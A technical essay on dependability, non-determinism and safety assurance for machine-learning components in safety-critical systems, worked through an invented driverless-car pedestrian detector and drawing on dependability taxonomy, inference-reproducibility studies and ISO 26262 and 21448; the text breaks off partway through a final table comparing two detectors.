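# Dependability and trust in safety-critical systems that use machine learning

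## Safety-critical systems, learned components and the language of dependability

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm its users, bystanders or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems among its examples. Until recently, nearly all the software in such systems consisted of rules that programmers wrote and other people could inspect. Many now also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data.

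Engineers have long defined dependability as a system's ability to avoid failures that are too frequent or too severe. They define trust as accepted dependence on a system. Both ideas developed around machines whose designers could explain how they worked, and how well these ideas apply to a system that is partly learned is an open question.

Safety engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates, even if some risk remains. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The tolerated level can be very low. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person taking one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. For the most critical electronic functions, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation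 Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) puts the standard at around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years.

### Where learned components sit, and what they are

Self-driving cars, such as those built by Waymo and Zoox, are the most familiar case. They rely on learned components to recognise what is around them because a public road is what the National Academies call an open world, with obstacles and behaviour that nobody has mapped or modelled in advance, and because nobody knows how to write rules that pick out every pedestrian in every image.

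The US Food and Drug Administration listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, and none used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The trade publication MedTech Dive, which tracked the same list, found that most are in radiology. The count does not show how many of these devices could injure someone by making an error, though a missed finding on a scan clearly can. In aviation, the European regulator EASA is moving toward domain-specific requirements for AI, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* during demonstrations in Cologne of AI systems for cockpit, safety and certification work.

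Most of these learned components are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to recognise pedestrians, developers collect images and annotate each with the right answer, such as the label "pedestrian" and the person's position. A formula called the loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, counting missed objects, wrong labels and wrong positions. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a network with zero loss on its training images may make mistakes on new ones.

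After training, developers usually fix the weights and install the network in the product. Running the fixed network on a new input is called inference. In vehicles, such networks are most often used for perception, which means turning raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. No single weight stands for a rule like "a person under an umbrella is still a person", and the committee judged that inspecting a large network's internals cannot reveal gaps in what it has learned.

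The same committee compares an error rate of 5 percent, which is excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with the 10⁻⁹ that safety standards require of critical subsystems, and concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per image and the second, in the usual form of the standard, counts dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, which makes the gap look even wider. But a wrong answer about one image is not in itself a dangerous failure, and most of the terms below describe how one can lead to the other.

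### A detector, a planner and brakes

An imaginary driverless car, with invented figures, serves as an example here. It works in one city. A camera sends ten images a second to a pedestrian detector, a neural network with fixed weights. For each image, the detector produces boxes marking where a person may be, each with a score between 0 and 1. It discards any box that scores below 0.5 and passes the rest to the planner. The planner combines the boxes with a map and the car's speed to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The planner in this example is conventional code, though not every real car's is. The brakes carry out the planner's commands.

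Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, place systems on a spectrum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". This car belongs at the perception end. Most of it is traditional engineering, but the learned part supplies much of its value and risk.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for what can go wrong. It grew out of an effort that began with a joint committee of computing societies in 1980. The vocabulary is still in use, for example in Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues' survey of learned components.

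The taxonomy starts from service, which is a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A user may be another system, so the planner is a user of the detector. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what the system is for. A failure is an event in which service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. Failure is defined by reference to the function, not the written specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification describes the function badly.

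Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road under a large umbrella. The training images included very few such people, and the resulting weights give them low scores. What counts as a fault in a trained network is disputed, but for the moment we can take it to be this flaw in the weights. The fault arose during development and lay dormant until the umbrella activated it. Inside the detector, the score for that part of the image is now 0.3, which is an error. The detector therefore discards the box, and it fails when it gives the planner a list with nobody in it.

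The car has not failed yet. A component's failure is a fault for the larger system that contains it, and for any other component that uses its service, so the chain begins again one level up. The planner's model of the road now shows an empty lane where the pedestrian is, which is an error, and the planner commands the car to hold speed, although its code runs as intended. The brakes work but stay off, and if the car hits the pedestrian, the car has failed.

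Many errors never get that far. Let the car travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, with the pedestrian first in view 40 metres ahead. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to bite and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 18 metres.

That leaves 22 metres, and the car travels 1.39 metres between images. If the planner brakes at the first detection, the detector can miss the pedestrian in fifteen consecutive images and the car will still stop in time. After twenty misses, the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. Avižienis and colleagues write that whether an error becomes a failure depends on the system's redundancy and on whether the erroneous state is overwritten before it is needed. Here, each new image gives the detector another chance to overwrite the error.

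*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models such chains in automated vehicles, for example when a poor image leads to a detection error and then a localisation error. It separates primary errors, which arise within a module, from propagated errors, which come from bad input upstream. The detector's low score is a primary error and the planner's empty lane is a propagated one, which matters when deciding which of the two modules to repair.

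The taxonomy also classifies failures by how they appear from outside the system. Returning an empty list when a person is present is a content failure, while returning a correct list half a second late is a timing failure. Failures can also be signalled, meaning that they come with a warning, or unsignalled. The umbrella case is unsignalled because the detector returns the same empty list when it misses someone as when the road is clear. Severity ranges from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit or beyond comparison with it.

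### Attributes and means

Dependability is an umbrella term for several properties. Avižienis and colleagues give five, and add confidentiality when security is at stake.

| Attribute | Meaning | In the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The detector is running when the car sets off |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The detector keeps finding pedestrians for the whole trip |
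| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | No miss ends in an injury |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | Neither an intruder nor a memory fault has changed the weights |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Developers can retrain the detector and install the new version |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure of information | Footage of the street does not reach strangers |

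Security has no row because it combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, with "improper" now meaning "unauthorised". English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese engineers usually write both as *anquan*. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) proposes a separate word for security because safety and security require different evidence. In Zhao's example, a vehicle's perception system can be a safety risk if its performance is limited, even with no hardware fault, and a security risk if its training data is poisoned.

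The attributes can conflict. A car that stops whenever its detector gives a middling score will injure few pedestrians but will spend much of the day standing still, so its builders must trade availability against safety. Because faults are unavoidable, no system has any attribute absolutely, and the taxonomy treats each one as a matter of degree and probability.

The same paper groups the methods for achieving dependability into four means. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system; for the detector, that includes collecting images of people in all weathers and labelling them carefully. Fault removal finds and corrects the faults that get in, as when testers discover the umbrella problem and developers retrain the detector. In fault forecasting, engineers estimate how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. Fault tolerance prevents the remaining faults from causing failures,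 for example with a radar that registers an obstacle that the camera's detector has missed.

Fault prevention, removal, forecasting and tolerance make up for one another's imperfections. Prevention lets some faults through, so removal is necessary. Removal misses some and can introduce new ones, which is a real hazard with retraining, so engineers need to forecast what is left. Tolerance mechanisms, such as radar, have faults of their own and need testing too.

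### Two definitions of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because the trust must be justified, a system that has merely been lucky does not qualify. Every real system fails occasionally, and the detector will sometimes miss a person in an image, but the definition does not specify when such failures mean that trust is no longer justified.

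Under the second definition, a system is dependable if it can avoid service failures "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". This can be checked by sorting the failures by severity, counting them, and comparing the counts with limits fixed beforehand. If the limits for the example car allow one needless hard stop per 1,000 kilometres and the car makes one per 2,000, it meets that limit despite these stops.

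The paper first gives this definition with "more frequent *and* more severe", but its later discussion uses "or". Under a strict reading of "and", a car whose failures killed people would still count as dependable if those failures were no more frequent than permitted. The intended word must be "or", which also agrees with the paper's own account of a dependability failure.

The second definition does not set the limits a system must meet. The original contract for the Advanced Automation System, meant to replace ageing US air traffic control computers, allowed a complete outage of three seconds a year, and in 1994 a new contract allowed five minutes. A system that was out for one minute a year would have gone from undependable to dependable without changing. The definition also gives no way to find out whether a given learned component meets its criterion. The authors note that experts considered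 it unfeasible, or not meaningful, to evaluate safety with respect to accidental development faults, and a flaw in a detector's weights, if it is a fault at all, looks very much like one of those.

### The same words in machine learning

Even engineers do not use these terms consistently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows another standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, the reverse of the 2004 order. Usage varies more when machine-learning researchers adopt the terms. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that "AI safety" often means preventing harm to humanity from AI in general, but they narrow it to compliance with safety standards. Khlaaf objects to treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intend, since the intention may itself be harmful. Avižienis and colleagues considered "trustworthiness"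 essentially equivalent to dependability in its goals, but in writing about AI it commonly includes ethics and law as well.

"Dependability" is the term most likely to mislead. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines it for a learned model as the ability to minimise prediction risk on a given test set, and keeps "safety" for the system as a whole. Prediction risk is reasonable to measure, but this is not the 2004 concept of dependability. For example, two detectors that each miss 2 percent of pedestrians on the test set are equally dependable by this measure, even if their misses follow different patterns. If the first detector's misses are random and independent from image to image, the chance that it misses the same person sixteen times in a row, enough to leave the example car too little room to stop, is 0.02¹⁶, or less than one in 10²⁷. The second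 detector finds forty-nine out of fifty pedestrians every time but always misses the fiftieth, who has an umbrella.

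## What "non-deterministic" means for machine-learning software

A detector's misses can look random even when nothing in its software is random. Successive camera images differ because the light shifts, the sensor adds noise and the car moves. A network that always returns the same detections for the same pixels can therefore find a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later. People often call such a network non-deterministic, but they also use the word for software that draws its answers at random, for rounding errors, and for models that change from one version to the next.

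Non-determinism is most usefully defined from the user's point of view, as the possibility of different outputs from what the user regards as the same input and system. The word "regards" matters because several of the cases below depend on something the user could not see.

### Five things the word covers

| What people mean | Where the variation comes from | In a detector with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
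| Random sampling | The software draws its output from a set of probabilities | Absent |
| Numerical differences | Rounding errors vary with hardware, software library and workload | Possible, usually tiny |
| Repeated training | Each training run ends with different weights | Absent from the installed copy, but the next version will differ |
| Change after deployment | The system keeps learning, or its maker updates it | Absent until an update arrives |
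| Unpredictability | Nobody can say what a fixed function will do with a new input | Always present |

Sampling is most familiar from chatbots. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and then draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to draw less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. The example car's detector computes a score and compares it with 0.5, without any sampling.

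Change after deployment can happen when a system learns from its users or when the provider of a hosted model installs a new version under the old name. A passenger may think of a car as the same car after an overnight update, although its detector has new weights. New inputs, such as electric scooters appearing in the city, do not count as this kind of change because the detector's function stays the same.

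The definition excludes unpredictability, because a detector can be unpredictable and still produce the same boxes from the same pixels. Many people probably mean unpredictability, though, when they object that a neural network is too non-deterministic for a safety-critical job. Fixing the random numbers or the order of arithmetic will make a system repeatable, but it does not show how a frozen detector will respond to its first pedestrian in a carnival costume.

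### How the order of addition changes an answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. They round the result of each addition to the available digits, about sixteen in the common 64-bit format. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives the example 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Working from the left, the computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰. The exact sum needs 22 digits, so rounding removes the 0.1, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. If the computer calculates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

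Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums. On a graphics processor, or GPU, a small program called a kernel carries out each operation and divides the work among many cores. When the GPU handles a large batch of inputs together, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, total them separately and then combine the totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which may change the last digits of the result.

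A public server can give a user different answers to the same question because the number of other people's requests it processes in the same batch varies. The server is deterministic given the complete set of requests, but a single user cannot see the others. A popular explanation is that the GPU's cores may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation inadequate, because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

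Differences this small matter only when a score is very close to the detector's threshold. One order of addition might give a pedestrian a score of 0.5000001 and another 0.4999998 (both figures are invented). The example detector would keep the box in the first case and discard it in the second. If the score were 0.9, the same rounding would not change the decision.

To see how often near-ties occur in text, the company asked a large language model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company installed batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers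 were identical.

The new kernels lost about 20 percent of performance in matrix multiplication. In a test with 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the total time rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better kernel for one of the operations, which is a slowdown of about 62 percent. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34 percent for its own deterministic mode.

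The same effect occurs in image generation. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators with the prompt and the random seed fixed. A seed is the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same numbers. Exact repeats of a run produced images that were identical to the last bit. Placing the same request in a batch changed nearly every image for most of the models, and moving to another type of GPU could change an image just as much. The variation came from how the models were run, so a record of only the prompt and the seed would not have shown it.

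One flipped tie can change the rest of a language model's answer because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The example detector processes each image separately, so a flip affects only one image, and the car can lose fifteen in a row and still stop. A pedestrian whose score hovers at 0.5 for a second and a half is in danger, but rounding has little to do with it. The car's computer also has no other users' requests to process, and its batch size never changes if it always takes one image at a time.

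### The same weights on different machines

A fixed batch size does not remove every numerical difference. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), ran fixed image-classification networks, which are closely related to pedestrian detectors, on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory. They found that the same network and image produced up to 26 different sets of output numbers. They call inference deterministic if a platform always gives the same output for the same input, and consistent if all platforms give the same output. CPUs were deterministic in these tests but not consistent. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs were not deterministic.

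On the GPUs, the outputs varied because of how the software chose its algorithms. At the start of each session, it timed several algorithms for every layer and kept the fastest. It timed each one only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer could change which one it kept. In 33 sessions on one GPU, the software chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs. These differences rarely changed the label that the network gave an image, at least for natural images.

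More recent work has found the same behaviour in language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that a model's answers can change with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, even without random sampling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three types of Nvidia GPU. The resulting settings matched across all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. The GPUs' special circuits for multiplying matrices also round differently from one generation to the next, and Nvidia does not document this internal rounding.

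An earlier remedy raised the precision of the arithmetic, so results still differed between machines, but rarely by enough to change the outcome of a near tie. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of every addition and avoided the undocumented circuits. Their results for the network's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, matched bit for bit on all three GPUs in all seven test cases. The whole model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with the earlier remedy. They did not rewrite the remaining layers, so their guarantee covers only the linear layers.

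The experimenters also found a difference unrelated to arithmetic. One model's software silently inserted the current date into every prompt, so when a test ran past midnight, inputs they had regarded as the same were different. Up to 37.6 percent of prompts then appeared to give different answers on different GPUs.

Small devices can avoid the problem more simply by doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap computers with ARM processors like those in phones. With floating-point numbers, switching to another library of kernels on one board changed the outputs for all 1,000 test images, but none of the labels. After they converted the network to 8-bit integers (quantisation), the outputs were identical on every board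 and with both libraries. Two larger networks, tested on 500 images each, also gave identical results on two different processors.

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most about 16,000, and a 32-bit total has room for some 131,000 such products. The larger networks needed sums of no more than 2,048 products. Some Intel-type processors are an exception, because one of their instructions caps any intermediate sum at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 should be 36,900 but comes out as 32,767. Which sums are capped depends on how the kernel pairs the products.

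Quantisation makes a network repeatable by turning it into a slightly different network. In the two larger networks, it changed the predicted label for 8.0 and 6.8 percent of the images, and the changes were the same on both processors. Developers who convert a detector this way therefore need to test the converted version, because good results from the floating-point original are evidence about a different function.

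### What repeated training changes

Training introduces far larger differences than inference does. It usually starts from random weights, presents the images in a random order and often crops or recolours them at random. Rounding errors add further differences, which training amplifies. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent led to a substantially different model (summarised in Coakley and Gundersen, *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, 2026).

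In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), the standard early study of the effect, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated the deliberate randomness of the training method from the accidental randomness of hardware and software. They trained each of several image networks from scratch ten times, or five times for the large ImageNet collection. Overall accuracy barely varied between runs. On ImageNet it was about 76.6 percent, with a standard deviation of no more than 0.1 points. Yet two networks from different runs classified about 15 percent of the images differently. Either source of randomness alone was enough to produce nearly all of this disagreement, so removing only one source reduces it very little.

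The instability was also uneven. On a dataset with 100 object classes, accuracy for the least stable class varied 23 times as much between runs as overall accuracy did. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the rate of missed positives varied 4.6 times as much for men as for the whole dataset, and men with a positive label made up 0.8 percent of the training data. Similarly, the example detector may miss few people with umbrellas, a rare group, after one training run and many after the next, while its overall miss rate stays at 2 percent.

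Making training repeatable could make it much slower at the time. The paper reports overhead of "up to 746%", but this figure is the GPU time as a percentage of the normal time, so the worst case took 7.46 times as long. That case used one unusually large filter size on a GPU that was already old. Across ten widely used networks on three GPUs, repeatable training took between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long as normal.

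Ten runs are too few to show how bad an unlucky run can be. Coakley and Gundersen conducted 186 experiments with image classifiers and forecasting models, each consisting of 100 training runs that differed only in the seed. For one small image network, the gap between the best and worst of the 100 runs shrank from 11 percentage points after ten passes through the training data to 1.5 after a hundred passes and 1.2 after two hundred, while average accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent. But with longer training, one forecasting model became both less accurate and more variable.

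A good average did not guarantee a narrow spread, and among image classifiers the two had no statistically significant relation. The study also counted underperforming outliers, which are runs that fell far below the main body of results. On average, there was one per hundred runs among image classifiers trained from scratch and 2.8 per hundred among forecasting models. A developer who trains a detector once cannot tell from that run alone whether it is an outlier. Testing the finished network can reveal a poor overall score but may miss a poor score for a small group. The results are also a reason to treat a retrained detector as a new component, even when its code and training images are unchanged.

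### Whether dependability needs determinism

The definition of dependability sets limits on failures and does not require a system to behave identically each time. Determinism is therefore not a precondition of dependability, though engineers sometimes treat it as one.

Determinism is not enough to make a detector safe. A detector that always misses a person with an umbrella is repeatable, and this is part of the danger, because it will miss the person again in the next image. Integer arithmetic would make every car in the fleet repeat the same error.

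Software can also be dependable without being deterministic. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find prime numbers, relies on random choices. A number that is not prime passes one round with a probability of at most one in four, so it passes forty independent rounds with a probability below one in 10²⁴. The software may behave differently on each run, but this limit on the probability of error holds for every number it tests.

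A detector that shifted and rescaled each image slightly at random before analysing it could benefit in a similar way. If it missed a person with an umbrella in 30 percent of images, independently each time, the chance of sixteen misses in a row, too many for the example car to stop in time, would be 0.3¹⁶, or about one in 230 million. The deterministic detector is certain to miss all sixteen. These figures are invented, and the benefit depends almost entirely on the miss rate and on the misses being independent. If the random changes hardly affected whatever makes the umbrella confusing, and the detector still missed 95 percent of the time, the chance of sixteen misses would be 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. No theorem limits the detector's errors as one does for the prime test, so its developers would have to measure them.

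Zhuang and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety. If developers fix every source of randomness, a second training run will reproduce the first, which helps anyone who needs to audit the process. But the reproduced network is still one of the many that training could have produced, and it will have any weakness on small groups that arose in the first run.

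The better argument for repeatability is that it helps the people who have to examine a system. When developers change a detector and rerun their old tests, they need to know whether a new result comes from the change or from rounding. Cooper and colleagues make this point about automated software testing, and Schlögl and colleagues warn that such tests may fail on some hardware for purely numerical reasons. Certification has a similar difficulty, since evidence from a data-centre GPU applies to the chip in the car only if the two agree closely enough. Randomised components also need more testing. One successful run on a recorded scene shows only that the component can succeed, so developers must repeat the scene many times to estimate how often it fails.

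The need for repeatability is clearest in accident investigation. Investigators would want to feed the car's recorded images through its detector and see whether it misses the pedestrian again. If the replay gives a different answer, they cannot tell what the planner received at the time of the accident. They therefore need to be able to replay a run, which is a weaker requirement than determinism. A car that logs its random seed, software version and hardware settings can use randomness on the road and still repeat its behaviour in the laboratory. Conde and colleagues obtained exact repeats, which shows that this can work, but the inserted date shows how easily a log can leave something out. If the car also stored the detector's original outputs, investigators could check the replay against them.

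Many practitioners consider repeatability part of being trustworthy. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners from fields including defence, aviation, banking and cars in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently and does nothing else. One in educational technology named repeatability alongside robustness and reliability, and one in insurance paired it with security. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that if the same question produces something completely different the second time, "people will not use the system".

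When the interviewers pressed him on generative AI, the same architect accepted that its wording could vary as long as the facts were correct, and said that success could no longer be binary. The study calls this position statistical trust, meaning that people accept variation within limits and monitor whether the system stays inside them. An architect of driver-assistance systems works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This target limits how often failures occur, so it could in principle apply to a randomised system, but he said that the field does not yet have the methods to show that such a target has been met.

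In the eighteen interviews about generative AI, the defence architect wanted the same input to give the same result, but he also wanted small changes to have small effects: "if I change the input slightly, you change the output slightly". The second expectation is easy to confuse with repeatability, but a frozen detector can be perfectly repeatable and still miss a pedestrian it had detected before, because of a little more rain on the lens. The interviews record what people expect of a system, not how often it fails, and their number and topic make them insufficient to establish what a pedestrian detector needs.

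## Failure, safety and availability without a complete specification

A complete specification for a pedestrian detector would have to define what counts as a pedestrian. It would have to include a person walking across the road, someone in a wheelchair, a road worker crouching behind a barrier and a man carrying a mattress on his head, but exclude a shop-window dummy and a face printed on the side of a bus. The list of such cases has no natural end. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that "pedestrian" is a human category, and that rules capture such categories only in part, so examples have to supply the rest. That is a good reason to train a detector instead of programming one, but it leaves safety engineers without the specification they normally work from.

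Training images do not replace a specification. A specification covers every input, including those not yet encountered, whereas a training set covers only its own images and may represent other inputs badly. Successful training does not verify the network either because, as Salay and Czarnecki note, the algorithm adjusts the network to match its training images as far as possible.

### What becomes of "failure" and "fault"

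The term "failure" still applies fairly well without a complete specification, because it refers to the system's function and not to the written specification. People can usually judge a single case even if they could not have written the rule beforehand. It is also easier to judge what the car does than how its detector classifies an image. Annotators who disagree about whether a toddler in a pushchair is a pedestrian still agree that the car must not hit the pushchair. However, engineers can no longer check the detector's output automatically, because a person has to look at each new image to tell whether the detector got it right.

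"Fault" is harder to apply. In the example, the car's detector gave a pedestrian under an umbrella a score of 0.3. That score is the error to explain, and a flaw in the weights was only a provisional candidate for its cause. A convincing candidate should pass two tests: changing it would have prevented the miss, and somebody could have recognised it as wrong beforehand.

The training data included few people under umbrellas, and a few thousand more such images might well have raised the score above 0.5. Every image in the set was genuine, and the only thing wrong with the set was this gap. It had countless other gaps, most of which will never matter, and nothing distinguished this one from them before the miss.

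A wrong label is much closer to what engineers ordinarily mean by a fault. If an annotator had skipped a woman because her umbrella hid her face, a colleague could have seen the mistake in the image and corrected it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that errors may be more common for particular kinds of input. Here, though, the annotators had labelled the few umbrella images correctly, so the labels do not explain the miss.

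The training objective is a better candidate. The loss function gave a missed person under an umbrella no more weight than any other missed person, so the network could reach a low loss while ignoring this small group. A heavier penalty for misses might have saved the pedestrian, but the detector would also have reported more pedestrians who weren't there. The choice of penalty is therefore a defensible design compromise, and so is the threshold of 0.5. A programmer chose that threshold and training never changed it, though the detector would have kept the box if it had been set at 0.25.

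The weights are closest to the error, since they turned these pixels into 0.3, but nobody can identify a wrong weight. Another training run would have produced different weights, which might have led to the same error. Calling the weights flawed adds little to the observation that the network gives such people low scores. A memory error that flipped one bit of a stored weight would be different, because the installed value would no longer match the released one. A routine check could reveal the mismatch, and reinstalling the file would repair it.

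The remaining possibility is that the requirements were incomplete. Suppose the detector had to find 98 percent of the pedestrians in the test set, and did. It met that requirement and still failed, so another must have been missing, perhaps a minimum detection rate in rain. This explains why the data looked adequate and the objective reasonable. But it has the same weakness as blaming the data, because the number of possible missing requirements has no limit and this one became obvious only after the failure.

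More images, a heavier penalty, a lower threshold or a stricter requirement might each have prevented the miss, and choosing which of these omissions to call "the fault" is largely a decision about who does the repair. The 2004 definition permits this choice because a supposed cause is enough to count as a fault. But only the wrong label and the flipped bit were wrong by a standard that existed before the accident. It is clearer to keep "fault" for such cases and use another term for a detector that works as built but is not good enough.

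### Functional insufficiency and two standards

A functional insufficiency is a limit of the intended design that can cause harm although nothing is broken. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions such as a dead sensor, a flipped bit or a bug in the code that resizes images. Its counterpart, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies, as in the umbrella case, or from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

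Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards, grade the risk of each from A to D, and derive safety requirements down to the level of the software. The grade determines how rigorous development must be. The standard relies mainly on this rigour, rather than on measured error rates, to bring software errors down to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of its verification and testing methods would still apply to a learned component, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each kind no longer apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the network, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but about three-quarters of the verification methods do not. The pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor readable internals, so at most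 about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can apply to it.

ISO 21448 explains harm differently. As Burton and Herd describe it, an insufficiency lies latent in the function until a triggering condition in the environment, here the umbrella, exposes it. This resembles the activation of a dormant fault, but engineers no longer have to maintain that anything is broken. They have to discover as many triggering conditions as they can, make the car safe under those, and keep the number of undiscovered ones small. They also have to set acceptance criteria, which can be accident rates.

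The standard distinguishes specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies. In a specification insufficiency, nobody has stated the right behaviour for a situation, such as whether a police officer's order to stop still holds while a lorry hides the officer. In a performance insufficiency, the component falls short of what its developers wanted, as when a little rain on the lens makes the detector lose a pedestrian. The umbrella miss could be either, depending on whether anyone had written a requirement about umbrellas. The new vocabulary therefore does not really settle whether the flaw is in the specification or the component, but engineers can use it to look for the next triggering condition without settling that question.

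Burton and Herd express the goal as a contract. Let M(i) be the network's output for an input i, A the assumptions about where and how the car operates, and G the guarantees that the output must satisfy. Ideally, G would hold for every input that satisfies A. Because some errors will remain in any realistic network, they ask only that

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion and the probability reflects how often each input occurs in real use. For the example car, A might include city streets and a clean lens, and G might be a box around every person within 40 metres.

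Uncertainty comes from the task, the data and the model. Developers do not know everything that can happen on a street, or how often, and they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The images they collect are an incomplete sample with imperfect labels. The model adds uncertainty because it may respond unpredictably to something new. Its scores also may not match the true chance of being right, so a score of 0.3 may not mean a 30 percent chance that a person is there.

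Testers cannot evaluate the formula directly, so they estimate a failure rate from a sample, often giving every image the same weight. Suppose that 2 percent of the pedestrians in the sample carry umbrellas, and that the detector misses all of them and nobody else. The estimated miss rate is 2 percent. On a wet evening when 30 percent of pedestrians carry umbrellas, the real miss rate is 30 percent, even though the detector has not changed. (These figures are invented, as are those in the next two subsections.) Testing on more images from the same dry streets would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 30 percent. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some uncertainty of this kind to remain whatever developers do, because the environment and the system are complex. They recommend an iterative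 approach that is open about how strong the safety claims are.

### Why a reliable detector can be dangerous

Every failure counts against a system's reliability, but only those with catastrophic consequences count against its safety.

A less reliable system can be safer if its failures do less harm. Suppose that a fleet of cars encounters people in the road a million times a year. Its detector is late in one encounter in 100,000, or ten times a year, and half of the late detections lead to a serious injury, so the fleet seriously injures five people a year. A second fleet, with as many encounters, carries residents around a gated retirement village at no more than 20 km/h. Its detector loses track of the scene in one encounter in a hundred, but the system always registers the failure and brings the car to a stop. This detector fails 10,000 times a year, a thousand times as often as the first,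 but the fleet injures nobody. A more reliable detector would reduce delays for the residents, but it would not make the village any safer.

Average accuracy, the usual headline figure for a learned component, measures neither property. Two detectors might each analyse 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show a person in the car's path:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
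| People missed, out of 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 9,000 empty scenes | 0 | 200 |

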